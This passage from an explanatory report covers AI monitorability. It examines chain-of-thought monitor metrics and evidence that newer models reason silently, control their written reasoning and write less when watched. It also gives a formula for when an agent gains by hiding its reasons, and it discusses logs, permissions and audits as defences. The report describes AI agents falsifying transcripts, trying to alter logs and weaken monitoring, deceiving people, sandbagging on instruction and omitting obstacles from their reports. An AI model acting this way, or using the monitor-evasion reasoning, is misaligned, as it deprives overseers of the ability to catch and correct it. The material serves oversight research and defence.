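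In its simplest form, the score is the share of real cases that the monitor flags (its sensitivity) multiplied by the share of other cases that it does not flag (its specificity). A monitor that flags everything has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity, so it scores zero, as does one that flags nothing.

The intervention tests need a correction, because a model might have given the same answer without the intervention, and then its reasoning has no influence to reveal. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, set out the full formula. Let p₁ be the share of runs that end in the expected answer when the model gets a hint, and p₀ the share when it doesn't. The hint must be responsible for at least a fraction

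R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the expected answers in the runs with a hint. If the monitor flags a share *d* of those answers, the score is

min(1, *d* / R) × √(s₁ × s₀)

where s₁ is the monitor's specificity in runs with a hint that did not end in the expected answer, and s₀ its specificity in runs without a hint.

In an invented example, a model gives the hinted answer in 80 of 100 runs with the hint and 20 of 100 without it. The hint therefore accounts for at least 60 of the 80 answers, and R is 60/80 = 0.75. The monitor flags 48 of the 80, so *d* is 0.6. Dividing by R gives a corrected sensitivity of 0.8. If both specificities are 0.9, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

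Fu and colleagues point out that the corrected sensitivity is a best case, because it assumes that all 48 flags fell on the 60 answers the hint had caused. If 20 of the flags fell instead on the 20 answers the model would have given anyway, the monitor would have caught only 28 of the 60, or 47%, and the score would drop to 0.42. The true rate could be anywhere between 47% and 80%, and more runs of the same test would not narrow the range. Guan and others derived equivalent limits in October 2026.

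The choice between best-case and worst-case scores can change a conclusion. When Fu and colleagues trained a small model to write more informative reasoning, its best-case score on one task rose by 12.45 points while its worst-case score fell by 6.22. One remedy is to choose questions that the model almost never answers as expected without the hint, because the two scores are then nearly equal. METR had done this by using only problems that the model had failed ten times.

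### Longer reasoning and larger models

The OpenAI study found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. This fits the theory, since a model that writes out more of its work gives the monitor more evidence. A separate OpenAI study reports that current models have little control over what their reasoning reveals, and less when they reason for longer.

OpenAI's result is compatible with Anthropic's hint experiments, despite an apparent conflict, since the unfaithful chains of thought in those experiments were longer than the faithful ones. Anthropic compared answers that happened to differ in length, and the long ones may have come from questions on which the model struggled or built an elaborate justification. OpenAI compared models allowed different amounts of reasoning, which is closer to the choice a developer makes.

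Reinforcement learning could have undone the benefit, since it rewards models for results whether or not anyone can follow the reasoning. The OpenAI study concluded that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability at the scale then in use. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, used it to train two small models for 800 steps on several kinds of task. Monitorability scores, which run from 0 to 1, rose by 0.06 to 0.17 on average in the first 300 steps. After that they changed by −0.04 to +0.09, although the models mostly kept improving at their tasks. Across the training runs, performance and monitorability were only weakly related, and sometimes negatively.

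Xiong and colleagues also found that models were consistently less monitorable on harder tasks. This doesn't fit a simple version of the argument from necessity, on which harder tasks should make models write out more of their reasoning. One possible reason is that a model can easily copy a hint even when it can't solve the problem. In METR's experiments, the clue itself was hard to use, which made the reasoning revealing. Monitorability may therefore depend more on the difficulty of the behaviour someone wants to detect than on the difficulty of the whole task.

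Size matters because a larger model can do more in each pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the largest Gemma 3 model has an opaque serial depth of up to 11,662 operations, and the smallest up to 4,490. A small model may therefore have to write down steps that a large one can do internally. The OpenAI study found that a developer could make monitoring easier by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The two would be about equally capable, but the smaller one would need more computation in total. OpenAI calls the extra computation a monitorability tax.

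Suppose a large model writes 1,000 tokens to solve each problem in a set and uses 10 units of computation per token. A smaller model uses 4 units per token but needs 4,000 tokens per problem to do equally well. The totals are 10,000 and 16,000 units per problem, so the tax is 6,000 units, or 60%. The user also has to wait for the additional text. If the smaller model can't solve the problems however long it reasons, the developer can't gain monitorability this way.

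*CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, used the phrase earlier to mean what developers give up by not training directly on the chain of thought. Strong training of that kind can teach a model to hide its intentions. In both senses of the phrase, developers can keep an agent readable if they are willing to give something up. This supports the modest claim that transparency requires a trade-off, and counts against the claim that developers are bound to lose transparency.

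### Long reasoning and long runs

Most of these tests concern a model that reasons at length about one question. An agent that works alone for hours instead makes hundreds of decisions, each of which may involve only a little reasoning. Whether a longer run helps or hinders a monitor depends on what the monitor is looking for.

A monitor that has a 30% chance of noticing a problem each time the agent writes something incriminating will probably miss it if the agent does so only once. If the agent does so at ten steps, and the chances are independent, the monitor will notice at least one of them 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote about their plans repeatedly, so their long runs gave a reader many opportunities to catch them. The invoice agent updated the supplier's account number only once, at step 31.

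Longer runs also produce more false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of innocent steps will raise a false alarm in about 5% of five-step runs. In a 600-step run, it will raise about six on average, and almost no run that long will have none. The company could make the monitor less sensitive, but that would make it more likely to miss an event like step 31.

Longer independent work therefore doesn't always make an agent less transparent. If the work requires long chains of reasoning, today's models have to write some of it down, and a monitor can learn more from an agent that is thinking hard than from one that acts at once. This depends on models continuing to write readable text, and measurements from 2026 have begun to cast doubt on that for some of the newest models. Written reasoning also reveals little about the easy decisions in a long task. An agent can accept a forged email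 without writing anything about it, and it makes more of these decisions as it does more work alone.

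## Are the newest models becoming harder to monitor?

In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, predicted that AI systems would become harder to oversee. In December it published measurements suggesting that this had begun, partly because the newest models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Most of the measured decline in oversight seems to have causes other than autonomy, though these models also work alone for longer.

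### A forecast based on interviews

Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) based *Loss of Oversight* on a literature review, their own analysis, and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, NGOs and universities. They concluded that oversight depends on properties that today's AI systems happen to have and may lose. For example, models reason in readable text, store memories and exchange messages as text, and have only a limited ability to recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. The report describes more than twenty ways such properties could weaken.

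Taylor and his co-authors rated each problem's likelihood and severity. They called a problem "likely" if they gave it a 55–75% chance of reaching the stated severity before AI systems fully automate AI research. Severity is how badly the problem would damage one source of evidence, such as written reasoning, and the highest rating means that overseers would have no clear fallback. The ratings are judgements, and they can't simply be added up, because one change in how developers build models could cause several of the problems at once.

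The experts disagreed about whether developers will switch to models that reason internally instead of in text. They also disagreed about whether watching an agent's actions would then be enough to prevent harm, in which case losing the written reasoning would matter much less. Other disagreements were about whether tests that tempt a model to misbehave reveal much about its behaviour in real use, and whether a model trained to be open about its reasoning would stay open outside training.

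AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary published at the same time as the report, judged that existing oversight methods largely worked well, and the report itself did not claim that oversight had already failed. Taylor's personal view was that overseers could usually catch a system that deliberately did something bad.

AISI then tracked several of these properties in the models it tested before release. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

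### Solving problems without writing

One AISI test measures how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the December findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested before could solve problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes.

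Both figures estimate how difficult the problems are, so the 40 minutes is not how long Astra thinks silently. After a short period of testing, AISI had put the figure at 30 minutes in September, when OpenAI began to release Astra. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the model's system card (OpenAI's published report on safety tests), notes AISI's warning that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would have made the estimate too high.

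To estimate such a horizon, researchers take problems for which they know roughly how long a person needs, and tell the model to answer immediately. They then fit a curve to the results, such as

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵏ)

where P(*t*) is the model's chance of solving a problem that takes a person time *t*, and *k* controls how quickly that chance falls as problems get longer. The horizon is *h*, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A separate group did this in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* and got a horizon of 18.7 minutes, with *k* at about 0.55. On that curve, Astra has an 80% chance of solving a problem that takes a person a minute and a half, and a 22% chance with one that takes about three hours. It can therefore sometimes solve quite long problems silently, but it is reliable only on short ones.

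The 18.7-minute estimate depends heavily on an assumption. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the group's 37 sets of tasks, which left too few failures to show where its ability ends. The actual results on the sets with short answers gave a horizon of two and a half hours. The group then added ten imaginary sets of problems, lasting 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to 18.7 minutes. Leaving out the sets that Astra had nearly mastered gave 9 minutes instead. The group concluded that the horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour.

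The raw scores are better evidence of a change. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, on 33 of the 37 sets, and the score on competition maths rose from 39% to 77%. The same group had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

Astra still can't solve every problem without writing out its reasoning. It solved 31% of the sudoku puzzles and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, another kind of number grid, although people finish these fairly quickly. But it could follow a chain of ten linked look-ups without a mistake, so its gains extend beyond calculations that a model can do in parallel. When the group added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt, Astra's score on competition maths rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contained no information about the problems, but they gave Astra more text over which to spread its calculations, and a monitor would learn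 nothing about those calculations from reading that text.

These results weaken the argument that a model has to write out its reasoning on hard tasks. A model like Astra may be able to reconcile a complicated bill without writing out the steps, in which case the monitor has to rely on whatever reasoning the model writes without needing to.

### Control over written reasoning

AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, recent models did this better than earlier ones but had difficulty sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI had no data on how often models do anything similar in ordinary use.

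OpenAI measured the same kind of control on more than 13,000 tasks. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that in chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about its reasoning 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. OpenAI prefers a low figure because a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't keep evidence of misbehavior out of it.

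This control has limits. OpenAI gave Astra maths problems to solve secretly while it worked on something else. Astra could solve them, but a monitor set up to look for this, with access to Astra's reasoning and actions, always detected it. OpenAI concluded that Astra can't hide reasoning it needs to write down, so the risk may be mostly limited to misbehaviour that doesn't need written reasoning.

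*Astra is hard to monitor* objects that written reasoning can help with a plan without revealing it. This seems right, since an AI agent handling invoices could write out a long reconciliation without revealing that it favours one supplier.

Models also behave differently when they know or suspect that they are being monitored. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning, the model sometimes wrote much less of it, particularly when it was doing something it shouldn't. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, first author on the 2025 monitorability paper, said that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions still worked reliably. AISI found that recent models get past action-only monitors more often than earlier models did.

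In one of AISI's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse in real use. Researchers can take this into account when the model writes down its suspicion, but they could not if the suspicion never appeared in its chain of thought.

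### Why Astra became harder to monitor

The Stack quotes OpenAI's system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of Astra's chain of thought compared with earlier models. The decrease varied by test, and in some tests monitors did almost perfectly or about as well as they had with GPT-5.6 Sol. Overall, Astra wrote less, so monitors had less text to examine.

Korbak attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence rather than to a change in the model's architecture or to training directly on the chain of thought. But the technology news site The Information had reported that a new technique improved the model's performance and may have made its reasoning less transparent. OpenAI disputes that report, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*.

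The technique is recurrent depth, in which a model sends its intermediate results through some of the same layers again before it writes the next token. This lets the model do more calculations in sequence between readable points, which increases what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call opaque serial depth. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that Astra uses only a small amount of recurrent depth and that OpenAI believes the effect on monitorability is minimal. The remaining disagreement is about the size of the effect, which outsiders can't measure without details of the design. This is one reason Redwood Research wants companies to publish independently verified figures for opaque serial depth.

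The same commentary argues that capability can't be the whole explanation, because monitorability fell further than earlier trends predicted. It also points out that Anthropic's models used to have much more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's. If control came only from general capability, companies with similarly capable models should have had similar results. The difference suggests that something in the training matters, though it doesn't show what.

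Later OpenAI research supports a mixed explanation. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers (2026) separately studied models' ability to reason without a chain of thought and their ability to control what they write in one. Models whose initial training had made them better at predicting text did better without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture also helped. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their chain of thought.

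This doesn't contradict Korbak outright. Developers can use reinforcement learning to reward a model's results without training directly on its reasoning, and an architectural change that matters in an experiment may have mattered little in Astra. But "intelligence" is too broad an explanation if two equally capable models could differ in how much they control their reasoning. The research also seems to conflict with an OpenAI paper from March, which, according to the commentary, found that reinforcement learning reduced control. The effect may depend on the kind or amount of training.

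Pachocki and his co-authors call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The next release fits that expectation. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is better than its predecessor at evading such monitoring in some tests.

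### How much of the decline comes from autonomy?

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a summary of the December report, begins by describing agents that work through long tasks with growing autonomy. This explains why monitoring matters more, but it doesn't show that autonomy made monitoring harder.

The maths test is the clearest evidence that greater autonomy didn't cause the changes AISI measured. It showed one of the largest changes, even though a model answering a single question, with no tools and no opportunity to act, has almost no autonomy.

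| Change | Probable cause | Effect of giving the same model less autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Solves harder problems without writing | Better initial training, some changes in architecture | None |
| Controls its written reasoning better | Reinforcement learning, text written by other models | None |
| Writes less when told about a monitor | Unknown, perhaps training | Probably little, if the monitor stays |
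| Produces more activity than people can read | Long runs, many agents at once | Less to read |

Only the last change comes directly from independent work. It is serious, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face produced far more text than three investigators could read. But long runs can also make monitoring easier, because models have less control over their reasoning when it is long. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra kept a task out of its reasoning quite reliably up to about 10,000 tokens and much less reliably after that.

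Autonomy might still make models harder to monitor indirectly. In their May report, Taylor and colleagues included greater autonomy among the pressures on oversight, alongside larger-scale training, greater capability and new ways of building AI systems. Companies that want agents to work alone for days may train them with more reinforcement learning, which may increase the agents' control over what they write. If so, the demand for autonomy would be part of the cause, but an agent trained this way would be harder to monitor even if someone approved every step it took.

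A fairly simple experiment could separate the effects of autonomy from those of capability and training. Researchers could give one model the same tasks with and without approval for each action, and with short and long time limits, then repeat the tests with an older model. If monitors did worse with the newer model under every condition, the cause would be capability or training. The cause would be autonomy if they did worse only when the agents worked alone for longer.

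Autonomy also affects how much harm a missed warning can lead to. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that an agent's incorrect actions can do more harm when it has more access and the stakes are higher.

### Would an agent gain by hiding its reasons?

One argument does connect independent agents with concealment. A system that pursues a goal has a reason to hide what it is doing if its overseers would stop it once they understood, even if it doesn't value secrecy for its own sake. For example, an agent that cares only about finishing a batch of invoices could benefit from not reporting that it skipped a required phone call.

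A simple model shows what the argument depends on. Let *B* be what the agent gains, by the standard of its own goal, if nobody stops it, and *L* what it loses if someone does. Let *q₁* be the chance that overseers stop it if it is open about its reasons, *q₂* the lower chance if it hides them, and *c* the cost of hiding them. Concealment pays if

(*q₁* − *q₂*) × (*B* + *L*) > *c*

Suppose that *B* is 10, *L* is 5, and hiding its reasons reduces the agent's chance of being stopped from 80% to 20%. The left side is then 0.6 × 15 = 9. If the agent can hardly do the task without writing out its plan, *c* might be 10, so it does better by being open. If it can do the work silently, *c* might be 1, so it does better by hiding its reasons. An agent that can solve problems without writing can therefore hide its reasons more easily and loses less by doing so.

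More autonomy doesn't always strengthen the incentive. If nobody reads the agent's reasoning, *q₁* might be only 25%. With *q₂* still at 20%, the left side falls to 0.75, below the 1 on the right side, so the agent has too little to gain from hiding its reasoning. But an agent with more freedom may be able to achieve more, which raises *B*. The argument applies most strongly to a powerful agent whose overseers would use its reasoning to stop it.

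If training rewards the runs in which a monitor notices nothing, it can favour concealment even if the agent never deliberately makes this calculation. But the argument assumes that the agent's goal conflicts with what its overseers want, and it doesn't show how often that happens.

The Hugging Face incident counts against a simple version of this argument, because those agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and still wrote about their plans in plain words. Astra's shorter reasoning under observation is closer to what the argument predicts. *Astra is hard to monitor* takes it as strong evidence that the model knows when it is doing something wrong and tries to hide it. Astra may instead have learned from text about monitoring to write less in such situations, without any lasting aim of its own. OpenAI's tests don't show which explanation is right.

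The 60.9% figure and AISI's omission test both come from models that researchers told to hide things, so they measure how well models can do it. OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately do badly on a test, when told to, without its monitors reliably noticing. A company should worry about such abilities, but a model that can hide things when told to may never do so otherwise.

The evidence of spontaneous behaviour is more mixed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes AISI simulations in which Astra sometimes deceived people while carrying out attacks nobody had requested. AISI warns that the model may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Astra also often disclosed what it wanted to do by asking for permission first, which the two older models never did. No person was there to refuse,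 and Astra sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval.

OpenAI has also reported that its agents tried to alter their own logs and weaken the company's internal monitoring. Their reasoning stayed transparent in those cases, according to 凤凰网, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it. In a separate study, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was significantly more likely to produce output that was misleading given its own reasoning, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to do this. So the most worrying behaviour doesn't appear in every new model, and when it does, the reasoning may still reveal it.

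OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. The omissions may be careless rather than deliberate, but a manager who reads only the reports would be misled either way.

Spontaneous concealment is hard to measure because much of the counting relies on the same monitors that may be getting weaker. For this reason, AISI treats its counts of uninstructed cheating as lower bounds. OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced roughly half as many of the more serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. But fewer warnings can also result from weaker monitoring. If an older model misbehaves in 20 of every 1,000 tasks and monitors catch 80% of the cases, they raise 16 correct warnings. If a newer model misbehaves just as often but monitors catch only 40% of the cases, they raise 8, which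 makes the newer model look twice as safe.

Astra's improvement may well be real, since monitors that also see its actions reportedly still work. To find out, someone would have to check the results of a random sample of tasks that raised no warning, without relying on the model's account of what it did.

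## Records, limits and review that keep pace with autonomy

Most companies that use an AI agent can't retrain its model, but they can decide what the agent may do, when it must stop, what their software records and which actions a person checks. These choices limit what can happen without anyone's knowledge and let a manager check results without relying on the agent's own account, though they don't make the model's reasoning easier to read.

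### Approving the plan and limiting the tools

If the manager approves a plan in advance, she knows which rules the agent is supposed to follow. Reading the plan takes a few minutes, no matter how many invoices the agent then processes. Rejection rates for Claude Code suggest that people also engage more with plans than with permission prompts.

But approval doesn't cover unforeseen problems, such as a changed bank account, and the agent may not carry out the plan correctly. The user study *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) scored the quality of the plan and the accuracy of the agent's actions separately. Participants edited an agent's plan for everyday tasks, such as arranging a trip or a currency transaction, and the agent then carried it out one step at a time. The study used an old model, GPT-3.5, and simulated tools, so it is more a test of the method than of how an agent would handle a company's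 payments.

Ordinary software can compare each action with the approved plan and halt the agent if they differ. The agent then needs new approval for each unplanned step, although people often choose an agent over a fixed workflow because it can handle such steps.

Narrow permissions let the manager rule out many things the agent could have done, though they don't show her what it did. If only a person can edit suppliers' bank details, she knows without opening a log that the agent didn't change them. In the fraud that cost the company 9,400 euros, this restriction would have blocked the agent's attempt to update the account number at step 31.

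The company has to enforce the limit outside the model. An instruction such as "never change bank details" is only more text for the model, which may misread it or give more weight to a convincing email. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a proposed design for long-running personal assistants, therefore puts limits on authority in the tool layer, the software that carries out the agent's requests. That software can refuse a forbidden request regardless of what the model writes.

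Permissions that are too narrow block legitimate work, so people make exceptions. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI, who warn that these exceptions pile up even though each one seems sensible. For example, the IT department let the invoice agent correct suppliers' addresses, but the same permission allowed it to edit their account numbers. People may also be poor at writing the limits, as the experiment with users' own permission rules suggested.

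In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) add that limits protect only against failures that someone could predict. A company also needs a way to notice failures that no one could predict.

### Undoing actions and stopping before them

Making actions reversible allows more time for review. The payment tool could hold each payment in a queue until ten the next morning so that the manager can cancel it. The queue gives her no new information, so it helps only if something makes her look at the right payment before ten. In the fraud case, nobody suspected anything for a month. The delay also makes some payments late.

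Some actions can't be reversed. In March an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it, according to Srikumar and Nguyen. Closing that kind of access doesn't make the data private again if people have already read it.

For these actions, the software can stop the agent beforehand. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that reorders routine supplies by itself. If a supplier proposes an exclusive multi-year contract, which exceeds the agent's authority, the software halts the agent and alerts the procurement director. The director sees the proposed terms, the evidence about the supplier, the market analysis and the rule that triggered the stop, and can approve, reject or change the contract. This is far more information than a one-line permission prompt provides, and the director has time to read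 it because such contracts are rare.

This kind of stop misses everything below the threshold, including several small contracts that together commit the company to as much as a large one. *Agent-Native Applications* suggests also checking for patterns over a quarter, such as a run of deals with unusually narrow margins. The company has already signed those deals by then, so these checks mainly help it set better thresholds for the next quarter.

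The agent could also decide for itself when to ask. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model an agent that either acts or asks at each step, while a person either trusts or oversees it. This gives the agent an extra choice without changing the underlying model. They prove an alignment guarantee when the interaction is a Markov potential game, which means that any change either player makes to their own benefit also raises a single shared function. An agent that has learned to value finishing the batch above everything else might not meet this condition, but a fixed rule that stops every payment above a certain amount doesn't depend on it.

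### The arithmetic of selective review

Suppose the agent takes 400 actions in one night, including searches, comparisons and about 20 payments, and the manager needs two minutes to review each action. Reviewing them all would take 13 hours and 20 minutes. If the software marks 20 of them (5%) as irreversible and she reviews only those, she finishes in 40 minutes.

The review then depends on the software marking irreversible actions correctly. Suppose there were actually 21 payments, and the software marked one as reversible because it went through a tool that normally only saves drafts. The marking is right for 399 of the 400 actions, an accuracy of 99.75%. The manager carefully reviews all 20 payments on her list, but nobody looks at the twenty-first. If that payment sends 9,400 euros to the wrong account, the money is lost, and her records wrongly list every irreversible action as reviewed.

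She could also check a random 20 of the 380 unmarked actions, which would take another 40 minutes. But the chance that the sample includes the mislabelled payment is only 20/380, or about 5%. For an even chance of finding it, she would have to review 190 actions, which would take 6 hours and 20 minutes. A small random sample is much better for detecting widespread mislabelling. If one in ten of the unmarked actions were mislabelled, a sample of 20 would have a nearly 90% chance of including at least one.

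Review can miss an error even when the software correctly marks which actions are irreversible. The change at step 31 was reversible, since anyone could have put the old account number back. The payment at step 412 was irreversible, so the manager would have reviewed it and found the amount, the delivery and the account number all in order. The software should therefore also mark actions that later decisions depend on. Reviewing changes to bank details as well would probably take her only a few more minutes a night.

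Selective review takes longer as the agent does more. At 4,000 actions a night, 5% is 200 actions, or 6 hours and 40 minutes of review. To stay within 40 minutes, the company would have to review each action faster or mark only one action in 200, in which case oversight would depend even more on marking the right ones.

### Outputs that are easy to check

If the manager needed 15 seconds for each action, she could review all 400 in an hour and 40 minutes. Checking a finished sudoku is much quicker than solving one, and Zhu, Lu and Ding, in *AI and Ethics*, propose designing AI systems' outputs to take advantage of this difference. For each payment, the company's software could show the invoice beside the order, the delivery record, the supplier's account number and the date that number was last changed. The manager would have spotted the fraud in seconds by seeing that the number had changed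 that same night.

Ordinary software should fetch these facts directly from the records. The analysis that Help Net Security describes found that reviewers who read an agent's own explanation tend to accept it, which makes their review less independent.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that it is enough, and often better, for an explanation to fit criteria that people have set and experts can apply, even if it doesn't reflect what happened inside the model. This is persuasive for work with clear rules, because the manager mostly needs to know whether the company owes the money. But the fraudulent payment met every criterion the company had set, so this kind of explanation is only as good as the criteria. A display of correct payments also won't reveal an invoice that the agent never opened, unless the software counts the invoices that arrived.

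Much of what agents produce is hard to check. Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?* reports that two researchers used an AI verifier on 1,000 economics papers written by AI agents and found at least one severe error in 842 of them. In a separate exercise, AI models and a human reviewer examined 100 papers that leading journals had accepted and found a grave error in one in ten. The methods differed, so the rates aren't comparable, and the AI verifier may have made mistakes. But a reader of one of the 842 papers would have had to work through the data and analysis to find the error.

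The same article describes an experiment on economic theory in which AI made a suspected flaw easier to check, but did not reliably replace the human judgement that finds the flaw. The accounts manager is in a similar position, because step 31 is easy to check once somebody suspects it.

### Automatic review

Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent, uses a second AI system to decide which of the agent's actions need attention. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak explain that many commands skip this reviewer because a list of permitted commands or an isolated environment already covers them. The reviewer judges the rest before they run, and can open files to see what a command would do. If it blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer way without interrupting the user.

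Cursor reports that its own reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. The company tested the reviewer on 6,122 labelled examples from about 12 hours of internal work, and on invented dangerous cases, but gives no figure for the dangerous actions it let through.

Without that figure, we can't tell from the 4% how well the reviewer protects anyone, only how often it steps in. In 10,000 reviewed actions, it would block 400. If 100 of the 10,000 were dangerous, the blocked actions might include all 100 or only 20, and the rest would be harmless. Gomes and McPeak also mention that some business customers previously had about 40% of actions blocked, but this can't be compared with the 7%, which is a share of chats.

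Automatic review uses computing power, but designers can reduce the amount. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computation for one set of output checks from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more intensive one only on whatever looked risky.

People still have to review the alerts that monitoring produces. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) use an economic model of a regulator that monitors firms. They conclude that when human reviewers are scarce, the false alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate, and that partial investment in AI monitoring can create a backlog instead of deterring violations. In the accounts department, if a monitor wrongly flagged 10% of the 380 unmarked actions, the manager would have another 38 to review, and her review time would rise from 40 minutes to nearly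 two hours.

The review also has to arrive in time. The OpenAI monitor that the Oxford and SaferAI researchers studied covered about 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, but with a delay of about 30 minutes, so a warning could come after staff had accepted the code. That may be good enough for code, which people can usually remove. For payments, the monitor would be useful only if the money stayed in the queue for longer than 30 minutes.

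### Logs that the agent can't alter

All later checks depend on the records, so an agent shouldn't be able to edit the only account of what it did. In the Hugging Face attack, agents falsified some of the transcript entries. The tool layer can log each request and its result, and send the log to storage where the agent has no permission to change or delete anything.

A company can also make tampering visible by giving each entry a fingerprint that depends on all the entries before it:

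hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, eₖ)

Here eₖ is the text of entry *k*, hₖ is its fingerprint, and H turns any text into a short code that is practically impossible to reproduce from a different text. Altering entry 31 changes its fingerprint and every later one. The company keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere, perhaps with its auditor, and compares it with the one in the log. A mismatch shows that someone has changed the log, but it doesn't restore the original entry.

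An intact log can still contain false information. It would record the fraudulent email word for word, and the email would look like an ordinary message from a supplier.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that when several agents share a task, no single log holds the whole chain of reasoning behind a decision. The company would need to give each invoice a reference number that every agent's log uses, so that an investigator can connect the entries. Srikumar and Nguyen want the whole industry to adopt a common log format that covers which model an agent called, which tools it used and which data it read. They also want rules on who may see the logs and how long companies keep them, since detailed records of an agent's work can include a lot of private information.

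They warn that recording every model call, reasoning step and tool call can become impractical for a bank that uses agents to sign up customers, partly because the data is spread across several companies. They recommend detailed records for high-stakes work and fewer for the rest. Storage alone would cost little. Even at 5,000 words per action, 400 actions produce two million words, or about 12 megabytes of text. Analysing that text every night costs more, so it would make sense to keep everything for a while and analyse only some of it. A company that discards routine entries might discard step 31.

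### Random audits

With reliable records, a company can audit a random sample of an agent's work, which finds some errors and might also discourage violations. Market Business News describes an October 2026 working paper in which the economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden model an agent that can take an unauthorised action and spend effort hiding it. Their results are theoretical predictions, which they did not test on real agents.

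In the model, infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions. Evidence of a violation must survive attempts to hide it, the agent must not know beforehand whether it will face an audit, and the company that sets the agent's objective must be able to build strong enough penalties into that objective.

A much simpler version shows why the evidence matters so much. Let *B* be what the agent gains from a violation that nobody discovers, *L* what it loses if someone does, *a* the chance of an audit, and *s* the chance that the evidence survives. The agent does better by obeying if

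*a* × *s* × (*B* + *L*) > *B*

Suppose *B* is 10 and the company audits 5% of actions. If the evidence always survives, a penalty above 190 is enough. If it survives one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed 1,990, and if it never survives, no penalty is large enough.

Gans and Holden also find that more frequent audits deter some violations but give the remaining violators a stronger reason to hide theirs. A company that finds fewer violations than last year therefore can't be sure that fewer occurred. They also consider tasks that can't be completed, where an agent that gets credit only for finishing may do better by trying something unauthorised than by stopping. They therefore discuss giving credit for a safe stop. This fits the Hugging Face attack, where the agents concentrated on tasks that no AI model had ever solved, though Gans and Holden's model was not designed to explain that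 incident.

Most customers can't meet the third condition. The accounts department can't penalize a model it only rents, unless the developer uses the audit results in training. The department's audits would still find mistakes and show which permissions to tighten.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* also recommends unpredictable audits, because an agent that exploits gaps in supervision could behave well only when it expects a check. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* chooses checks to maximise the chance that at least one of them finds a problem, within a fixed budget. If check *k* has a chance *sₖ* of finding it, the combined chance is

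1 − (1 − *s₁*) × (1 − *s₂*) × …

A check that catches 60% of problems and another that catches 50% would together catch 80%, provided they miss problems independently. If both take the account number from the same altered supplier record, the second adds nothing.

*Audit Evasion*, a mathematical study of organisations that hide problems from inspectors, identifies a case in which the inspector should follow a schedule fixed in advance rather than visit at random times.

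### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act makes several of these designs legal requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many that affect people's jobs, credit or access to public services. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Article 13 requires them to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it properly. Suppliers must also provide instructions that describe each system's capabilities, limitations and oversight measures.

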